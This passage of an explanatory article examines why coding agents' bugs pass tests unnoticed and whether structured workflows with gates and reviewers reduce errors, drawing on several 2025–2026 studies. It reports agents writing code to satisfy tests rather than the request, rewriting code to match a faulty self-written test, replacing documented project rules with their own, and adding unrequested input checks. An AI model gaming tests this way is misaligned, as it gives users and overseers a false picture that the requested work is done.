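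One developer, for example, asked for code to draw white text with a black outline on an image. Anyone can see whether the result is right, and the developer used the code. Another asked about logging and gave plenty of technical background, but no expected behaviour to test the answer against, and did not add the code to the project. Most prompts resembled the second in giving more context than ways to check the answer, with average scores of 1.48 for context and 0.58 for verification.

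These are associations, and developers who can say how to check a result may simply understand their problem better. Adopted code is also not necessarily correct. People scored verification for the adopted code, but Sserunjogi and colleagues used a language model to score it for the code that developers rejected. The model agreed fairly well with human judges on the rejected cases, but a difference between the scorers could still explain part of the effect. Context mattered most for how much of the adopted code survived. Each extra point for context was associated with about 12.5 percentage points more of that code remaining in the final version.

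### Isn't guessing part of the job?

A competent engineer knows without being told to charge each customer only once, and one who asked about every unstated detail would be very hard to work with. One could argue that a benchmark that withholds requirements penalizes agents for filling in gaps as people do every day, and that a model that fills them sensibly is doing its job.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. People evidently rely on others to fill such gaps, and 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project.

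But inferring a requirement is different from guessing it. In the payment example, an engineer would look at the logs before writing the retry module and see that the first payment had gone through. Agents often skip this step or ignore what they find. Liu and colleagues read 100 failed attempts at their tasks. In 25 of them, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In another 21, the agent ran the program and saw output that showed the violation, but never fixed it.

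Telling models to infer unstated requirements helps only partly. When the prompt told the frontier models to treat the request as evidence of what the user needed rather than the complete specification, the share of requirements they met at the first attempt rose by 16 to 34 percentage points, but stayed well below their results with full information. Making the agent write a plan first did not raise the share of completed tasks for any of the three models Liu and colleagues tried, because the agents often stopped exploring too soon and then carried out an incomplete plan.

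The agent could not have inferred the other half of the missing requirements from the project, and a good engineer would tend to ask about them. Trinh and colleagues describe an experienced engineer as someone who works out what they can alone, and asks when many readings are equally plausible and the wrong one would waste hours. When they trained a fairly small model with rewards for relevant questions, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in a domain it had not trained on. So the reluctance to ask probably comes from how developers train these models, and is not a fixed limit.

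Writing the refund function from earlier takes both skills. If the company's terms of service are in the project, an agent can look up whether a month always counts as 30 days. But there may be no written rule on whether to return the money to the customer's card or issue it as credit, in which case the agent has to ask.

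## Why do some bugs pass unnoticed?

A wrong guess about the refund does little harm if a check exposes it before customers cancel. A bug goes unnoticed when every check someone runs gives the same result with or without the bug.

### Tests that miss the faulty case

Bugs often pass unnoticed because of gaps in the tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.1 worked on a CSS layout engine, which positions the elements of a web page. The engine passed every test the agent could see, but it got the size of floats (elements, such as pictures, that text flows around) wrong. Only 2 of the visible tests concerned floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

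Agents typically stop once the visible tests or their own tests pass, so errors and missed requirements that those tests don't cover can easily remain in the code. The length of a run doesn't help identify failures either. When the same model passed a step in some runs and failed it in others, the passing and failing runs took about equally long.

*AgentSWE* (2026) found the same problem when coding agents had to build other agents. The coding agents adapted their work to the example cases they could try, and the agents they built failed on requirements that those cases left out. More example cases and an instruction to test changed the scores, but results on the hidden cases stayed low. *Building to the Test* (2026) shows that agents also sometimes write code to satisfy the tests rather than the request. When they do, a passing test suite is weak evidence that the requested software works.

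Some of the bugs Cynthia and colleagues found in merged repairs probably got through because no test ran the faulty lines. The scanner reported 48 bugs, and 23 of them were calls with the wrong number of arguments. Such a call crashes the program when it runs, so either nobody had run those lines before the merge or the scanner was mistaken. Claude Code wrote 16 of the 23 calls but only 15 of the 1,210 pull requests, so a few pull requests may account for most of these calls.

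### Tests that repeat the mistake

Agents write many of their own tests, including the expected answers. Suppose an agent writes both a function and its test as if every month had 30 days. The test for 10 July then checks for a refund of 20.00 euros, which is what the faulty function returns, so the test passes. Adding more tests based on the same assumption would not reveal the bug.

In one run in *Multi-step SWE*, Qwen 3.8 Max was working on mail software that uses a standard command for moving messages. It wrote a test with the command's arguments in the wrong order, then changed the code to match the test, although the document that defines the correct order was in its workspace.

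An agent's own tests can reveal little about the errors in its code. In *TensorBench* (2026), the code from 68.6% of Claude 4.7's failed attempts passed at least 90% of the tests that the agent had written. Some of these runs still had a failing test, so not all of the failures were silent. The high pass rates may also mean that the code was nearly right.

*FeatureArc* (2026), in which agents extend a program in stages, looked at how much of the task the agents' tests addressed. Even when the tests targeted all the criteria for a stage, 45% of the stages failed the hidden tests. Shared misreadings can't explain all of these failures, because 62% of them came after an earlier stage had failed without the agent noticing.

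Sometimes the agent does see a sign of the bug but accepts it. While working on a program called PDAL, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got NaN ("not a number") where the documentation specified 0. It accepted the result because the code from the previous release also returned NaN, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

### Errors that the code hides

When a program can't carry out an instruction, it normally raises an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it. If the program stops, a coding agent can respond to the error message. But code can also catch the exception and carry on, or avoid it by supplying a default value.

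Suppose the refund program looks up a customer's monthly price in a list:

```python
price = prices[plan]
price = prices.get(plan, 0)
```

These are two ways to write the same step. If someone adds a new plan but forgets to enter its price, the first line stops the program with an error. The second uses a default price of 0, so the customer gets a refund of 0.00 euros, which looks like the normal result for a cancellation on the last day of the month. A default is sometimes correct, as in a program that counts words, where 0 is the right value for a word that hasn't appeared yet.

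In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent changes such details. For 1,377 benchmark tasks, they deleted the code inside the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite it from a description. They kept only the versions that passed all the tests of existing behaviour. An agent then attempted the original task twice, once starting from the developers' functions and once from the rewritten ones.

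The four models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did worse on the agent-written functions than on the developers' functions in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Across all tasks, only the attempt on the developers' code succeeded in 292 cases, and only the attempt on agent code succeeded in 162.

A language model recorded the differences between the two versions of each function. If the agent had changed how the function checked its input or handled errors, the odds that an attempt succeeded only on the developers' version, rather than only on the agent's, were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). The complexity and length of the rewritten functions made no clear difference.

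In one C program, for example, the original function returned zero when an operation failed, so the rest of the program could detect the failure. For certain errors, the agent's version instead printed a message and continued. In a Go program, the original function stored the time of the latest heartbeat, a regular signal that something is still running. The agent's version did not store it, so the program later reported an empty date. Both versions passed the existing tests, and the changes were discovered only when a later task added tests that depended on the original behavior.

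Such changes explain only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 of the cases in which only the attempt on agent code failed. The model attributed 54 of the failures (20.6%) to a difference in the rewritten function and judged 195 to be unrelated to it. However, the study could detect a hidden error only if a later test triggered it.

### Changes that break older behaviour

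A change can also break a feature that used to work. If the company starts selling annual plans, an agent might change the refund formula to suit them and test it only on annual plans. The tests pass, but customers on monthly plans now get the wrong refund.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, collected data on how often this happens. They built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects, and checked that the developers' own changes still passed the tests from earlier tasks, except for a few tests that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. Starting from the developers' code, Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Luna solved 55% of the second and third tasks, but only 41% without failing a test from an earlier task. About a quarter of its successful changes therefore broke something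 that had worked before.

The agent couldn't see those earlier tests. In a real project they would often be part of the test suite, and anyone who ran it would notice the failure.

Pan and colleagues also ran each later task starting from the code the agent itself had left after earlier tasks. Across 1,996 pairs of runs, with five coding systems and two models, this lowered the share of tasks that ended with all old and new tests passing from 33.6% to 19.6%. In 68% of the runs that started from the agent's own code, that code already failed a test from an earlier task, and only 1.9% of those runs ended with every test passing.

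The 68% mainly shows that failures from unsolved tasks stay in the code, where the next change may build on them. It is not a count of broken features. At the second task, the starting code fails an earlier test exactly when the agent did not solve the first task, and the agents solved only about 43% of first tasks.

This happened in a library that reads lists of changes between versions of a file. The agent had to add a function that accepts such a list as a string. Its code split the string into lines and discarded the characters that mark the line ends, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept strings. The agent copied its earlier line-splitting code, and the new feature failed for the same reason. When the same agent started from the developers' version of the first change, it solved the second task.

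Agents seldom find errors from earlier stages on their own. In *FeatureArc*, the agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 used about 15% of its actions for testing after both failed and successful stages.

Errors accumulate over longer sequences of requests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. They completed fewer than two in five of the chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test.

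The problem does not seem to be that agents' code is hard to extend. Pan and colleagues found that when the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the next task went about as well as on the developers' code or slightly better (a difference of +2.7 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). *BOBA* likewise concludes that agent code is nearly as good a base as human code once someone has verified it.

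This is hard to reconcile with the results of Patel and colleagues, whose agent-written functions had also passed the existing tests. Patel and colleagues tested older models, and many of their tasks require larger changes. In the tasks Pan and colleagues used, the developers' changes have a median length of only 17 lines, which leaves less room for hidden differences. The existing tests in the two studies may also have differed in thoroughness.

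### Demands that no test states

Code can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable. Developers who review a change often ask for more than a fix for the reported problem. For example, they may want an error message to name the unsupported data type, or a fix to leave the public interface unchanged so that other people's programs keep working.

In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned such review comments into 303 tasks in 75 Python projects. For each task, they inserted a bug into a project and wrote one set of tests for the bug and another for the reviewer's demand. They also prepared two repairs. The first passed both sets, which showed that the demand could be met. The second fixed the bug but violated the demand, which showed that fixing the bug didn't automatically meet it.

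The table gives the results as percentages, with and without the demand in the instructions. The last two columns cover only repairs that fixed the bug.

| Model | Fixed the bug, demand stated | Fixed the bug, demand not stated | Met the demand, stated | Met the demand, not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.7 | 70.0 | 64.4 | 54.2 |
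| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2 | 15.8 | 46.4 | 20.8 |

Of the 644 repairs that fixed the bug, 221 (34.3%) violated the requirement even when the instructions stated it. About half violated it when the instructions left it out. A team that ran only the tests for the bug would have accepted all of these repairs. Unlike the SWE-bench repairs that passed weak tests but were incorrect, these did solve the reported problem.

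The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural fix could violate the requirement. The models they tested are also not the newest. Stating the requirement may lead models to fix fewer bugs, since all four did so when they also had to satisfy it. Each model made only one attempt per task in each condition, so the smaller drops may be due to chance.

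In repairs that fixed the bug, GPT-5.5 met 81.6% of the demands to distinguish a missing value from an empty one, but only 63.0% of those to apply a repair beyond the reported case. It met 62.5% of the demands about releasing resources, such as closing files after use, and 71.0% of those about performance and structure. A program that doesn't close its files can pass a short test and then fail after running for days. Slow code can also pass, because a test with ten customers won't show that a calculation takes hours with a million.

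Security flaws often go unnoticed because they do not affect ordinary use. Suppose the refund program never checks that the person cancelling a subscription owns it. It will still pass every test in which customers cancel their own subscriptions. Only a test in which one customer tries to cancel another's would reveal the flaw, and a developer who hasn't thought of the attack is unlikely to write that test.

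Cynthia and colleagues used SonarQube to scan 1,210 merged repairs from real projects and found 83 new security hotspots, which are passages that a person should review because they could be unsafe. The most common types concerned encryption (33), directories that any user of the computer can write to (22) and weak cryptography (17). SonarQube rated 7 of the 83 as high risk and found no vulnerabilities, its category for more definite flaws.

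These figures don't measure how often agents write code that an attacker could exploit. Many hotspots are harmless, and a scanner generally can't detect a missing ownership check, because it has no information about who should be allowed to cancel. The study also didn't compare the repairs with human ones. People leave such flaws in accepted code too. During the preparation of Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark based on open-source projects, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in one project's own solution, which the company reported to the maintainers.

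### Would a maintainer merge the change?

FrontierCode grades more than the behaviour of the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method, which the new version largely keeps. Maintainers write tasks based on their own projects and list what they would require before merging a solution. Some criteria, such as correct behaviour or leaving unrelated files alone, are blockers, while others, such as readability, only affect the score. Hidden tests check the behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as style.

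The grader can also run the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they have to fail. A test that passes both before and after the repair can't detect the bug.

Version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness. If a request describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on Cognition's benchmark, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When the benchmark launched two weeks earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Kimi K3 scored only 17.7%, but it solves 97.5% of the tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro.

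Kimi K3's pass rate and its FrontierCode score measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that most of its test-passing code contains silent bugs. A pass rate is the share of tasks solved. FrontierCode gives a solution zero if it fails any blocker, and otherwise a weighted share of the available points. A model's average score therefore can't be higher than the share of its solutions that clear every blocker. For example, if 60% of a model's solutions cleared them all and earned 82% of the points on average, the model would score 0.60 × 0.82, or about 49%. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, so at least that share of its solutions cleared every blocker, and probably more.

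The tasks also differ in how much they specify. In the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the instructions are supposed to state all the behaviour that the tests check, whereas FrontierCode deliberately leaves some of it for the agent to infer. Task descriptions in FrontierCode's first version were about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Stricter criteria and harder tasks can also lower the same model's score. Kimi K3 scored 44.2% on FrontierCode 1.1, well over twice its score on version 2.0.

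Finally, a solution can fail a blocker even though it works. One task in the original benchmark asked for a function that the whole project would use to print warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line and printed the rest directly. The output matched that of the maintainer's version, but the code failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

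## Why might a structured workflow produce fewer errors?

Agents guess at missing requirements, stop when the tests they can see pass, and build later work on earlier mistakes. Engineers ordinarily address these problems by writing the requirements down, having someone else check the work, and finishing each stage properly before starting the next. A structured workflow builds these steps into the software around the model, so they happen on every run, even when the model would have skipped them.

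The strongest argument for workflows combines five claims. A small step leaves a model less room for error than a large one. Written intermediate work, such as a list of rules or a plan, exposes a misunderstanding before any code depends on it. An independent check catches mistakes that the code's author missed. A gate keeps faulty work out of later steps. Finally, a record of each step lets a person review how the code was produced. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, a workflow could keep excellent records and still have useless checks.

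### Who decides the next step?

Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, define a workflow as a directed graph, which is a set of points with arrows between them. Each point is a step with its own model, instructions and tools. Each arrow leads to a possible next step and can carry a routing rule, a condition that decides whether the work goes that way. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) gives a similar definition. Developer guidance from Microsoft also allows steps that ordinary code or a person carries out. A workflow for the refund function might look like this:

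| Step | Who does it | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the refund rules | Model | Step 2 |
| 2. Check the rules | Someone in accounts | Step 3 if they are right, otherwise step 1 |
| 3. Write the code | Model | Step 4 |
| 4. Run the tests | Harness | Finish if they pass, otherwise step 3 |

In a structured workflow, ordinary code controls the order of steps, so the model can't skip a check or declare the job finished while a test fails. An agent with the same tools might take the same steps, but only if the model chooses to each time. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes such an agent as able to do anything but guaranteeing nothing, since "every step rides on a sampled decision". In an example from *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), code chooses the next step by testing whether `old_gen_usage > 0.9`, so the same reading always leads to the same step.

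A structured workflow guarantees the order of the work but not its quality, and a fixed order doesn't suit every job. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones, where nobody can predict the number of steps. Programming is often open-ended because the files that need changing depend on the task.

### Do smaller steps leave less room for error?

People usually split a task to make each call to the model easier, but more steps also mean more chances to fail. If a workflow has four stages and each is independently right 95% of the time, all four are right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Splitting therefore reduces errors only if it makes the steps easy enough to offset the extra chances to fail. If a model gets a whole job right 80% of the time in one call, four independent stages would each have to succeed about 94.6% of the time to match it.

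A step might become easier for several reasons, one being that the model has less text to deal with. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, tested this by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, keep a running balance through a ledger of transactions, some of which referred to earlier ones only by number. In one version, a single conversation covered the whole ledger. In the other, a new conversation took over after every five transactions, starting from a note with the balance and recent entries. The table gives the percentage of ledgers that ended with the right balance.

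| Transactions | One conversation | New conversation every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 64 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

In the single conversation, the model got 2.7% of transactions wrong while the text was shorter than 2,000 tokens, and about 71% wrong once the text exceeded 36,000 tokens.

A handoff also has a cost, because the note may omit something that the next step needs. Anchan and Sen calculate when the handoffs are worth it. They measure the loss at each step as −ln(*s*), where *s* is the chance that the step succeeds. In their simplest case, this loss grows by λ for every token in the conversation, each step adds *k* tokens, the note is *n* tokens long, and a handoff adds a loss of *h*. Starting afresh at every step is then better once the number of steps exceeds

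2(*h* + λ*n*) / (λ*k*).

With illustrative values of *h* = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, *k* = 400 and *n* = 300, the threshold is 21.5 steps. If accuracy doesn't fall as the conversation grows, λ is zero and the handoffs never reduce errors.

The advantage of small steps should therefore shrink as models get better at handling long conversations. The ledger is also already divided into equal steps, whereas someone has to decide how to divide a programming job and may divide it badly.

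In a second experiment, closer to the problem of lost requirements, Anchan and Sen placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between an instruction about the answer's format and an arithmetic question. The model got about 6% of the questions wrong with or without the longest text. But with the longest text, 51 of 200 responses left out the answer line that the instruction required, and 47 of those 51 had the right number. A workflow that repeats the requirements at each step might prevent such omissions, though Anchan and Sen did not test this.

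### What can early review and gates prevent?

*A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) describes how a research team at Infobip, a cloud communications company, divides its work with coding agents into research, planning, task definition and implementation. People do most of their reviewing during research and planning, because the team found that an early error can spread into the plan and then the code, and that correcting generated code can leave it bloated and fragile. These findings come from the team's experience rather than measurement, and Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that no established metric shows whether their workflow does better than handing an agent the task directly.

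The refund function shows why early review might help. If the list of rules includes "every month counts as 30 days", someone in accounts who knows the company's rule can correct that line in seconds without reading any code. In the finished function, the same assumption appears only as the number 30 in two places. If the same model writes and approves the list, the error may become harder to remove, because later steps rely on the list without rechecking it.

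Some errors never appear in a plan. In the Upwork experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna described the rule for malformed data correctly and then wrote code that broke it. A gate after the coding step could still catch such an error.

The benefit of gates is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose a stage fails with probability *e*, the gate catches a share *q* of the failures, and the model then gets one more try, which is as likely to fail as the first. Anchan and Sen give the remaining chance of failure as

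*e*(1 − *q*) + *qe*².

Suppose each stage has a 5% chance of error (*e* = 0.05), its gate catches 60% of errors (*q* = 0.6), and a rejected stage is redone once with the same chance of error. The chance that a stage's final output is wrong is then 2.15%. Four such stages are all correct about 92% of the time, compared with 81% without gates. If half of the failures have a cause that also misleads the checker, *q* falls to 0.3 and all four stages are correct about 86% of the time. The calculation assumes that gates never reject good work.

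A workflow can also leave a record. At Infobip, a task registry stores each task's status and acceptance criteria, and a log lists the actions, test results, changed files and failures. A reviewer could use such a record to trace the number 30 back to the list of rules and see whether anyone approved it, although the record doesn't make the code more correct by itself. An agent's transcript contains much of the same information, but the reviewer may have to search through hundreds of tool calls to find it.

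### How many errors does a check remove?

Let *p* be the chance that code is right before a check, *d* the share of wrong code that the check catches, and *f* the share of right code that it rejects by mistake. Among the code that the check accepts, the share that is wrong is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *p*(1 − *f*)].

Of 1,000 programs with *p* = 0.8, *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The check rejects 120 of the wrong programs and 40 of the right ones. That leaves 840 accepted programs, 80 of which are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% among all programs to about 9.5% among accepted programs.

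Suppose that half of the wrong programs come from a misreading that the checker shares. For example, a reviewer who also believes that every month has 30 days will accept the refund function. The check catches none of those 100 programs and 60 of the other 100, so 140 of the 900 accepted programs are wrong, or about 15.6%.

More checks of the same kind don't catch errors that come from a shared misreading. If every error is equally open to detection, a second independent check with the same *d* and *f* lowers the error rate from 9.5% to about 4.2%. With the shared misreading, the rate falls only from 15.6% to 13.8%. Even a check that caught every other error and never rejected correct code would leave 100 wrong programs among the 900 accepted, or 11.1%.

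There is good evidence that code a model has just written influences how the model checks it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected generated programs that ran but gave some wrong results, choosing those with faults that were hard to detect. When models wrote tests after the faulty code, the tests caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the models wrote the tests first, from the task description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference. The order of steps therefore matters, and a workflow can require tests first, although tests written in that order still missed most of these faults.

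A reviewer that runs on a different model might share fewer of the writer's misreadings. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. Reviewing in a new conversation instead of the original one made no significant difference.

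Different models' errors are not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Song reports that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

False alarms also matter, because a check lowers the error rate of accepted code only if it rejects faulty code more often than correct code (*d* > *f*). Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix any problems.

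Generated tests can cause the same problem. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined a sample of invalid tests written by models and found that 28% checked for behaviour that the specification did not require. A workflow that required code to pass such a test would reject correct code, and the model might then break the code to make the test pass.

### Can one model play every role?

Many workflows assign roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer to separate agents that all run on the same model. Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single conversation with that model can reproduce the whole workflow. At each step, the model receives the instructions for the next role and everything the roles have written so far.

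The proof has three stated conditions. Tools must always have the same effect given the same input. The routing rules may depend only on the visible history and tool results. The model must choose its tokens by a fixed rule, or both versions must use the same random choices. The setup also requires each role to see the same history in both versions.

At the first step, both versions give the same model the same text, so each possible output has the same probability in both. If the outputs match, so do the tool results and the next role, and the second step also starts from the same text. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

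In tests with GPT-4o mini, an automatically designed workflow solved 78.8% of the tasks in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, whether it ran as separate agents or as one conversation. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the score fell from 72.1 to 68.4 in one conversation. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the experiment didn't fully meet its conditions. For example, the single conversation placed each role's instructions after the earlier text, whereas a separate agent gets them at the start. (Xu and colleagues also built OneFlow, a program that designs workflows to run in this way.)

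The result shows only that the separate agents are unnecessary. Workflows may still be useful, because the single conversation follows the same graph, with the same instructions, tools and routing rules. The result doesn't apply if the agents see different information, such as when a reviewer gets the request and the code but not the programmer's reasoning.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reach a related conclusion from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents write to each other based on *C*. The data processing inequality states that

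*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A planner's summary of a request can't reveal more about what the company wants than the request and the project files do. The comparison assumes that both systems spend the same number of tokens on reasoning and that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. In experiments with multi-step questions, a single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest.

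Language models don't make perfect use of the information they have, so an extra role can still help. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) splits the chance of a wrong decision into two parts. One part remains even if the planner makes the best possible use of its information. The other comes from using that information badly, and a second look can reduce only this part.

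In one example, a planner used short reports to solve eight scheduling problems and got five right. A reviewer who reread the same reports also got five right, because the planner's decisions were already the best that the reports allowed. A reviewer who could open the original records got all eight right. Eight problems are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show how a reviewer can correct errors by checking information the planner didn't have.

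In the refund example, a reviewer running on the same model might notice that July has 31 days, since the model already has that information. But rereading the code can't settle whether the company prefers account credit to a card refund, because that information comes from outside the code. A different model can also help because it was trained differently.

Running a self-contained function gives its true output, which a model could in principle work out from the text but may get wrong. Running a program can also reveal facts that the text doesn't contain, such as how a payment service responds to a cancelled card. *PACE* (2026) lists several ways around the limit that Tran and Kiela describe, including using external tools, running code, and dividing up material that one agent would handle badly.

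A structured workflow requires an agent to run code and ask questions. An agent can do both without a workflow, so the requirement matters most for models that would otherwise skip these steps.

### What evidence would support each claim?

Each claim predicts something different, so an experiment can support one and count against another.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
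| Smaller steps leave less room for error | Splitting helps more as jobs get longer | One agent does equally well on long jobs |
| Written plans expose misunderstandings | Reviewers correct misreadings in the plan, and fewer reach the code | Reviewers approve the plans, but the code misses as many requirements |
| Independent checks catch mistakes | The check finds errors that the author's own review misses | The check misses the same errors, or rejects right code as often as wrong code |
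| Gates stop errors from spreading | Removing the gates but keeping the stages leads to more faulty programs | Removing the gates changes nothing |
| A record makes review possible | People with the record find more faults, or find them faster | People do equally well with only the code |
| Separate roles help in themselves | Separate agents beat one conversation with the same model, instructions and tools | The two do equally well |

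The most informative experiments are ablations, which remove one part of a workflow and leave the rest unchanged. Comparing a complete workflow with a single request can't show which part helped. It may not show that the structure helped at all, because a workflow usually makes more calls to the model. For a fair comparison, the model without the workflow should get the same amount of computation, which it could use for longer reasoning or several attempts.

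The tests that grade the final code also have to differ from the tests that code must pass during the workflow. If a workflow can retry until its code passes the grading tests, its pass rate will rise even if the code still gives wrong results on every other input.

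## Do fixed stages and divided roles make the code more correct?

In 2023, researchers began to organise language models like the staff of a software company. ChatDev gave copies of a model different roles, such as designer, programmer and tester, and had them build a program by exchanging messages. MetaGPT used similar roles, but each passed a standard document to the next. SOEN-101 (2024) based the arrangement of roles on established ways to run software projects, such as Scrum, in which a team works in short, repeated rounds. Agentless (2024) had no roles and repaired existing projects in three fixed steps: locate the faulty code, write a repair and check it.

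In *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025), Shafin, Rafi and colleagues say that role-based systems of the time produced better organised code with fewer errors, but mostly on single functions. They tested whether the approach also works on larger pieces of code, and which stages matter.

### Four roles in a waterfall process

The tasks came from ClassEval, a set of 100 exercises. In each, the model writes a Python class, a group of functions that share data. The exercise names every function and describes its inputs and results. An average of 33 tests check each class.

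Shafin and colleagues arranged four roles as a waterfall, a process in which each stage finishes before the next begins. A requirements engineer rewrites the exercise as a requirements document, an architect turns it into a design, and a developer writes code from that design. A tester then writes tests from the original exercise and runs them, and the developer gets up to three rounds to repair the code. Other roles comment on each document before the work moves on. All the roles in a run use the same model.

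The table shows how many of the 100 classes passed all their tests. The models were inexpensive ones from 2024 and early 2025.

| Version | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, no workflow | 35 | 46 | 21 |
| All four stages | 21 | 32 | 22 |
| Without requirements | 23 | 29 | 24 |
| Without design | 21 | 31 | 29 |
| Without testing | 22 | 19 | 17 |

Shafin and colleagues summarise these results as changes of −37.8% for GPT-4o mini, −39.8% for DeepSeek and +9.5% for Claude. These are relative changes, and they match the average over all four versions of the workflow, three of which leave out one stage. With all four stages, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek each solved 14 fewer tasks than with a direct request, and Claude solved one more.

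Each version produced only one program per task, and the study gives no confidence intervals. If the two sets of 100 results were independent samples, the 95% interval for the drop would be about 2 to 26 tasks for GPT-4o mini and about 1 to 27 for DeepSeek. Both drops are therefore probably real, but most of the differences between versions of the workflow are too small to interpret.

Claude's result is less of an exception than it looks, because the workflow seems to have made its answers more complete without making its code more reliable. When Claude received a direct request, 49 of its 100 answers lacked the class that the tests needed. With the workflow, only 2 did, yet Claude solved just one more task. It went from solving 21 of the roughly 50 exercises where it delivered a class (about 42%) to solving 22 of about 98 (22%). The missing classes may have belonged to harder exercises,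 so the two percentages aren't fully comparable.

The kinds of failure also changed. In each cell of the next table, the first number is for the direct request and the second is for the full workflow. A program can appear in more than one row.

| Kind of failure | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or renamed code | 4 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 50 → 2 |
| Wrong logic | 35 → 51 | 29 → 52 | 18 → 43 |
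| Result in the wrong form | 23 → 26 | 21 → 23 | 13 → 22 |
| Faulty or excessive input checks | 2 → 14 | 3 → 9 | 1 → 10 |
| Unclear exercise or faulty test | 47 → 59 | 52 → 49 | 24 → 49 |

Many of the new failures came from checks that nobody had requested. None of the models wrote an overly strict input check when asked directly for the code, but with the workflow GPT-4o mini did so in 9 cases and the other two models in 6 each. In the refund example, a function might reject a price of 0 even though the company offers a free plan. A cautious engineer might welcome some of these checks, but the code has to behave as described to pass the tests, so the extra check makes it fail.

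The last row of the table weakens the case against the workflow, because when an exercise is unclear, the workflow's code may follow a sensible reading that the tests reject. But the direct requests were tested on the same exercises with the same tests, and such cases can't explain the DeepSeek drop, because their number fell slightly.

Shafin and colleagues describe the workflow's code as cleaner and easier to maintain, but their SonarQube scans only partly support this. With all four stages, breaches of coding conventions per line fell by 36% for GPT-4o mini, 18% for DeepSeek and 5% for Claude. Maintainability problems barely changed (−3%, +3% and +5%), and the scanner found more places where the code would be hard to adapt.

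### Why did the testing stage matter most?

Without the testing stage, DeepSeek solved 13 fewer tasks and Claude 5 fewer, while GPT-4o mini solved one more. Only DeepSeek's drop can be distinguished from chance, and only barely. Removing the requirements or design stage had no consistent effect.

Testing was the only stage that ran the code, which probably explains the difference. Without testing, Claude left out the class in 17 answers instead of 2, and GPT-4o mini gave six functions the wrong name. Both faults cause an error as soon as a test calls the missing part, so they are easy to repair. The requirements and design stages only produced more text, and they had little to clarify because the ClassEval descriptions were already detailed.

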